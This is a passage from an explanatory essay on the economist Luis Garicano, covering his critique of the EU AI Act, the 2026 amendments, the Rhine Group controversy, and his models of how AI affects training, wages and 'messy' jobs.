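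He blames those on incentives. The EU budget is only about 1% of the bloc's income, and the EU has no direct power to tax, so its officials and politicians build their reputations by passing laws. He imagines a senior Commission official responsible for housing, who has few powers and little money and whose best route to promotion is a new directive. Members of Parliament will help, since legislating is their job, and national governments can show they are acting without confronting interest groups at home. Once the law exists, repealing it would require the people who fought over its details to admit they were wrong.

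This is a plausible account of why the EU produces so many laws, and Luis had seen the process from inside. But he gives little weight to the possibility that legislators kept the Act because they, or their voters, wanted protection from AI, and he offers no evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

### The case for the Act

The best argument for the high-risk rules is that people often cannot tell when an AI system has harmed them. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system does not see the other candidates, the training data or the error. With logs and documentation, a regulator can find the mistake later, and testing may prevent it. A single EU law also spares companies from following 27 national ones, an aim Luis shares.

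Defenders also dispute that regulation is why Europe is behind. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, attributed the gap to Europe's fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent. The AI Act's timing supports her argument. Luis noted in his Silicon Continent post that American companies produced 40 large AI models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three. The EU's rules for such models did not take effect until August 2025, so they cannot have caused that gap, although the prospect of them may have discouraged some investors.

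Luis's best evidence comes from the GDPR. He told Epoch AI that about 15 studies had found that it reduced venture capital, led to fewer start-ups or raised costs. This is good reason to expect the AI Act to have economic costs too. But the GDPR applies to almost every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act's high-risk rules cover a shorter list of uses, and studies of investment do not measure what people gain from more privacy. There is no direct evidence on the high-risk rules yet because they have not come into force.

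### What the EU changed in 2026

Draghi called in September 2025 for the EU to suspend the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks. Two months later, the Commission proposed changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them in June 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. Most high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply less than a week later. The table shows the main dates as of December 2026.

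| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses banned by the 2024 Act | February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI tutors | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists changes in the law beyond the postponed deadlines, including new banned uses, more freedom to process personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. That larger role partly addresses the complaint about scattered authorities. The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause in AI regulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who also thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes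 "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only bought time.

Luis wrote in 2025 that the EU had no mechanism that encouraged it to correct itself. That was too pessimistic, because within a year the EU had postponed the rules he disliked most. But legislators kept most of the duties those rules impose, as one would expect from his argument about lock-in. The AI tutor is still a high-risk product, and its makers have 16 more months to prepare.

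### Catastrophic risk and the most capable models

Luis's post treats the fear of extinction in 2023 as a cause of bad legislation and does not discuss whether the danger is real. He was also dismissive at first in his interview with Epoch AI, describing an "existential risk pandemic" after ChatGPT appeared. His interviewer, Anson Ho, then asked about AI systems that might gradually lead society away from what people care about, and added that the rules on systemic risk affect only the companies with the most capital. Luis replied that this was "maybe a different story", and that existential risks in very large systems "do deserve additional scrutiny".

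He therefore accepts in principle that the most capable models need stricter rules, though he does not make this exception in his post. He mentioned that the Act requires developers to test such models by trying to make them misbehave, but did not say whether this was enough or what he would require instead.

Garicano does not think anyone can slow AI down. If the United States stopped, he said, China would carry on, and people who say that "we" should steer the technology rarely explain who "we" are. This is an argument against a pause but not against safety tests, which the EU can require of any model sold in its market whatever China does.

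He also dislikes the way AI companies talk about the danger of AI. He told Mounk that he understood why companies selling subscriptions exaggerate what their technology can do, but not why they keep "threatening people with extinction". The only motive he suggested was justifying their valuations, and he did not consider that some of them might believe the warnings.

### The Rhine Group

Luis moved from commentary to organised advocacy on 24 August 2026, when the Rhine Group launched with Draghi and Collison as co-chairs and him as executive director. The group aims to revive the reforms in Draghi's report. In its founding statement, *We are not too late to change Europe's trajectory*, the three note that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European, and warn that a stagnating Europe will gradually lose the ability to pay for defence, health care and pensions.

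In Il Foglio's *The bicycle belongs to Draghi* (2026), Luis said that Donald Trump's election and the wars had drawn attention away from reform. He said it was crazy to think Europe could lead the world by writing rules for technology it did not produce. Google can manage the costs of the GDPR, he said, but they are a serious obstacle for a small Italian or Spanish start-up. He avoided calling for deregulation, a word he considers controversial, and instead complained that countries impose their own rules on companies on top of the EU's.

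The group is based in Geneva, according to Il Foglio's *Economists and start-up founders to reform the EU* (2026). Its members receive research papers in advance and discuss them under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Eurometal's *Rhine Group* reported that the group had 55 members at its launch, including 12 from France and 12 from Germany, and that its first session would take place on 20–23 September.

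The Rhine Group's *Members* page lists economists such as the Nobel laureate Bengt Holmström and John Van Reenen, one of Garicano's co-authors on the factory study. It also lists people with a role or direct interest in regulation, including Benoît Cœuré, who heads the French competition authority, and Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs Siemens and advises the Commission on industrial AI. Garicano told Il Foglio that the mix was deliberate, because academics can have grand ideas without knowing how to put them into practice.

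Alberto Alemanno (2026), a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, objected to the group three days after its launch, in *Whose Europe Is Draghi’s Rhine Group Building?*. He agrees that Europe has a serious problem, but thinks Draghi's reforms have stalled because common borrowing, subsidies and simpler rules shift money and power from some people to others. He argues that experts cannot resolve that kind of conflict, and that a closed forum should not decide what sort of economy Europeans want before they have debated it in public.

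Alemanno argued that even the figure of four companies in 50 favours one remedy, because if Europe's failure is a lack of giant technology firms, the answer is to help firms become giants. He also cited *The Constitution of Innovation*, a 2025 essay in which Garicano, Holmström and Nicolas Petit proposed making prosperity the EU's overriding purpose. He considered this a serious argument but a political one, because it ranks growth above social and environmental aims.

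His other complaints were about the group's members. Only one of the 54 then listed was identified with a country that had joined the EU since 2004. The group included bankers, investors and executives, but nobody from trade unions or consumer groups. Collison, who leads a group worried about dependence on foreign platforms, sits on the board of Meta. The publisher of *Le Monde* and the editors of *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* had also joined, although their journalists ought to scrutinise the group.

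The group responded to one of these points. By 7 September it had invited four more members, from Romania, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland, according to era.gv.at's *Four new members join Mario Draghi's Rhine Group* (2026). Three of them work in technology or defence companies and the fourth, Stefanie Stantcheva, is an economist at Harvard, so organised labour and consumers gained no representatives. There is no record of a direct reply from Garicano to Alemanno.

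One could reply that the group cannot decide anything, since only governments and the EU can change the law, and that officials speak more frankly in private. Lorenzo Robustelli (2026), in *Draghi’s Rhine Group, with allies, is seeking to encircle EU governments*, reported a Brussels expert's view that national governments are the group's real target because they are blocking the reforms. Fabian Zuleeg, in *Europe does not need more recommendations to enhance competitiveness*, feared that it would become one more forum with too little influence to change anything. But if the group does change governments' minds, Alemanno's objection becomes stronger, because the public will not know who persuaded them.

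## Writing on AI and work, and the book Messy Jobs

In Garicano's hierarchy model, firms need layers because knowledge is held by people, whose time is limited. AI changes this because a company can run as many copies of an AI model as its computing power allows. In his work on AI, Garicano examines where those copies fit in a firm and what happens to the people above and below them.

### AI as a cheap worker or a cheap expert

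In William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, a July 2026 interview, Garicano distinguished "robots below" from "robots above". With robots below, a star trader replaces junior staff with AI agents. If the agents handle the common problems and pass on only the rare ones, the trader can supervise many of them and earn more. With robots above, a nurse takes a hard case to an AI instead of a doctor. She can treat more illnesses, so her pay may move closer to the doctor's. Any human experts who remain can also serve more workers, because fewer questions reach them.

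In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) built both cases into the hierarchy model. The paper is not fully independent of Garicano, because they credit him with shaping how they presented it and his co-author Rossi-Hansberg was its editor.

In their model, people differ in the share of problems they can solve. AI has one fixed level of knowledge, and anyone can rent it. Autonomous AI can do a worker's job or answer questions, while non-autonomous AI, or a "co-pilot", can only answer questions. The table applies their formulas to the values in their illustrations, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population, a solved problem is worth 1, and answering a question takes half the time a worker spends on a problem.

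| AI available | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous, solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous, solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Co-pilot, solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Co-pilot, solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI helps the top expert most. She can supervise about 3.5 AI workers if they solve 42.5% of problems and about 13 if they solve 85%. Her pay is the same in both cases because the better AI costs more to rent.

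The least knowledgeable workers lose from weak autonomous AI, because the best experts switch to supervising machines and leave these workers with worse advisers. They gain from strong autonomous AI, which can advise them itself, and gain even more from a co-pilot. A co-pilot's advice is almost free because, unlike an autonomous system, a co-pilot can't earn money by working alone. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a government that limited autonomy to protect low earners would give up some output.

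People who know exactly as much as an autonomous AI always lose, since a firm can rent a perfect substitute. At the 85% level, their pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

Nobody becomes unemployed in the main model, but only because Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more work than people and machines can do together. When they drop that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. They also assume that some problems remain too hard for AI. If AI can solve everything, even the most knowledgeable people earn less than before.

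### How juniors pay for their training

Robots below also take over the work that juniors learn from. Gary Becker, one of Garicano's teachers at Chicago, argued that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills because a trained employee can take them to a competitor. In a 2017 model, Garicano and Luis Rayo, now at the Kellogg School of Management, explained that firms train people anyway because juniors do routine work in return, and the firm passes on its knowledge slowly enough to keep them. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts.

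In a simplified example of the bargain, a fully trained lawyer produces 100 a year, and income loses about 10% of its value for each year of waiting. A trainee who can already produce 37 a year does about equally well leaving now or working ten years for nothing and then earning 100 a year. The firm can therefore keep the trainee for ten years if it teaches them enough at the start to produce 37 a year and then lets their output grow by about 10% a year. Starting lower would make the early work less valuable, and starting higher would leave the firm less knowledge to trade for work. The best starting point is always 1/e of full output, or about 37%, where e is Euler's number, roughly 2.72.

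Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, added AI to this model. If AI alone can produce 20 a year, a trainee who starts at 37 is still worth hiring, and the bargain doesn't change. If AI can produce 50, the trainee has to start above that, and will work only about seven years in exchange for the remaining knowledge. If AI can produce 90, that falls to about one year. But AI may also make the fully trained lawyer more productive. If her output rises to 200 while AI alone produces 50, the ratio is 4 and the ten-year bargain still holds.

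*Training in the Age of AI* calls this the expertise leverage ratio. If the ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it. The revised version of the paper compares the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, instead of with AI itself, but the threshold is the same.

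Garicano told Epoch AI that nobody had measured the ratio in real professions, and he agreed with his interviewer that any estimate could soon be out of date. The model therefore explains what would make a career path collapse but cannot yet identify which paths will. As *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out, the model follows a single expert and novice, whereas AI may also change which juniors learn from which experts.

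Garicano has suggested that companies hire fewer juniors and train them by having them review AI output. He also expects universities to take over some of the training that firms used to provide. The journalist Peter Coy writes in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano warned that graduates might otherwise end up paying for internships.

### Clean jobs, messy jobs and the autonomy threshold

Garicano published *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach* in June 2026 with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong. Coy traced its main idea to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because buying every service separately in a market is costly. The book applies this to jobs, arguing that one person does many different tasks because splitting them between people, or between people and machines, also has a cost.

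A clean job consists of one repeated task whose result is easy to check, which makes it easy to train AI on. A messy job combines many tasks that affect each other. AI replaces a worker only when it passes what Garicano calls the autonomy threshold, the point at which it can do the work without a human. This threshold is higher for messier jobs. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) illustrates the threshold by comparing cruise control, which helps a driver, with a self-driving car, which doesn't need one.

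Truck driving is Garicano's example of a clean job. Owens (2026) explained in *Take the messy job* that other people load the truck and plan the route, so the driver has almost a single task. Once trucks can drive themselves, the supply of driving no longer depends on the number of drivers, and drivers' pay collapses. Garicano thinks regulation is the main protection for jobs like this.

Radiology is one of Garicano's examples of a messy job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become good at reading scans, but demand for radiologists grew. Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person* cites a small 2013 study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time looking at scans. They also talk to patients, advise other doctors and train staff. A radiologist who knows the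 patient's history reads the scan better, so separating the tasks would make the reading worse.

Bundling only partly explains radiologists' success. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* attributes part of the shortage to an ageing population. If AI read every scan instantly and the other work stayed the same, each radiologist could handle about 56% more patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists unless demand grew by at least that much. Garicano expects demand to grow, perhaps with people having a full-body scan every month.

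His own theory also implies that high pay is a poor sign that a job is safe from AI. In the New Year's letter, he wrote that AI makes people with simple tasks more productive and better paid "until their work is worth nothing". A rising salary is therefore consistent with both a messy job and a clean one that AI is about to take.

Garicano's third example is a manager at a bank who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances well, but he says the manager needs that analysis when she meets the client, so the bank can't hand it to somebody else. This is convincing if she learns by doing the analysis herself, but if reading a good AI report prepares her just as well, the analysis and the meeting are easier to separate than he suggests.

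### Weak bundles and falling wages

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), Garicano, Li and Wu turned the idea into a model of a job with two tasks. AI can help a human with one of the tasks or take it over. In a weak bundle, the tasks cost little to separate, so AI takes one and the job shrinks. In a strong bundle, separating them costs too much, so the human keeps the whole job and a larger share of what customers pay.

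Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* gives three reasons why a bundle can be strong:

- **Customers' needs are hard to predict.** Wu studied a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. Routine calls often turned into delicate ones, and a manager said that switching between AI and staff would cost too much.
- **One task helps with another**, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient.
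- **It is hard to tell who caused a mistake.** If AI drafts a document and a human signs it, clients and regulators still want someone to hold responsible.

When a weak bundle splits, wages can fall even for people who keep their jobs. Suppose 100 advisers each serve one client a day and spend half their time on paperwork. If AI takes over the paperwork, they can serve 200 clients a day. If lower prices attract only 140, there is work for 70 advisers, and competition between the 100 drives down their pay. If 250 clients come, pay can rise. If the paperwork was the part that required training, people from outside the profession can now compete too. A nurse with an AI adviser is therefore better off only if demand grows or if a licence or some other barrier still limits who can be a nurse.

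Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks. Their employment in the United States is more than 60% below its dot-com peak because customers could easily book flights and hotels without them. Average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that the machines left agents with the more valuable work, but relative pay would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had simply left.

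Accounting provides better evidence because it allows a comparison between two related jobs. A 2013 study gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation, yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow by 5% through 2034. It expects employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose work is easier to separate, to fall by 6%. These are forecasts, so they don't yet show that the bundle protected anyone.

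The book's advice to take the messy job has an important exception. Coy reported that Garicano considers receptionists at risk even though every visitor wants something different, because the work requires little expertise and a kiosk may be good enough. Gans (2026) pointed out another problem in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, which is that a strong bundle can save the senior job while eliminating the less expert one that used to supply the automated task. For example, the bundle that protects a law partner's job may also lead the firm to stop hiring associates.

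### The dispute with Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Garicano replied in Silicon Continent that Amodei was confusing automating tasks with eliminating jobs. He does not expect mass unemployment in rich countries that can pay for the transition.

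Garicano has sometimes made his disagreement with Amodei look wider than it is. In the William Blair interview, he attributed to Amodei a prediction that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. His post correctly attributes that prediction to Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Amodei's jobs forecast is about entry-level workers, and Garicano agrees that AI is disrupting their careers.

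The evidence on young workers supports both men in part. Garicano told Epoch AI about a 2025 study of some 62 million workers, which found that junior employment was falling in occupations exposed to AI while senior employment grew. Companies were mostly hiring fewer juniors, not dismissing them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, an August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. That gap is well short of half, but Amodei's deadline has not passed.

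In an earlier study with other co-authors, Brynjolfsson had also found that an AI assistant helped inexperienced customer service agents most. Garicano reconciles the two results with the autonomy threshold, arguing that AI helps junior workers until it can do the work without them. This is plausible, but neither study tests his theory of bundles. A direct test would compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily firms can separate their tasks. At Markus' Academy he acknowledged that there was little good research on which bundles would survive.

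Even so, he estimated there that clean jobs would make up only a few percent of employment. That may be too low. Mounk told him that about 5% of the world's male workers are drivers, and Garicano also counts routine programming and contract drafting as clean work.

### Could the argument survive better AI?

In the Capitalisn't episode *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean pressed Garicano on the limits of his framework. He told them that people can spend their lives on chess and still play badly, yet it was the first thing computers mastered. The example is a good counter to the view that difficult work is safe from AI, but it does not show that messy work will stay safe.

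By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves. That fits Garicano's "robots below". But Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Research involves choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, which makes it a messy job by Garicano's definition.

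The argument from bundles depends on AI remaining weak at something. A human keeps the job if AI can do all but one of the tasks in a strong bundle, but once AI can do them all, the firm can hand over the whole bundle, and the cost of splitting it no longer protects the worker. Garicano told Mounk that machines will probably never fully acquire the personal knowledge that managers use, such as which electrician is reliable, partly because employees won't share knowledge that gives them power. But an AI that handled the hiring and the complaints could learn much of it without asking them.

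His argument about authority is less vulnerable to better technology. Contracts cannot cover everything, so someone has to settle disputes between people with conflicting aims. Employees accept decisions they dislike if the process seems fair and the person responsible can lose their job over a mistake. Nobody can sue or meaningfully fire an AI agent. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle gain this kind of authority, but that would require new laws and institutions, and the human equivalents took centuries to build.

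This could keep humans in charge even of AI that was better at every task, but it doesn't determine how many. One accountable manager might answer for hundreds of agents. Mounk similarly argued that if a thousand people have to supervise self-driving cars and a million are qualified, the wage will be low.

Mounk also asked what would happen if demand for white-collar work fell by 25–30% over 10 or 20 years. Garicano agreed that the transition could be hard and compared it to the decades of stagnant wages early in the Industrial Revolution. He expects growth in health care and energy, new occupations and the remaining messy jobs to prevent lasting mass unemployment. When Mounk objected that robots might eventually do much of the manual work too, Garicano said that competition would make robots cheap and that the gains would go to whatever remained scarce, including human labour. This argument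 holds only if the economy still needs many people. In the version of Ide and Talamàs's model without unlimited work, it needs only those who know more than the AI.
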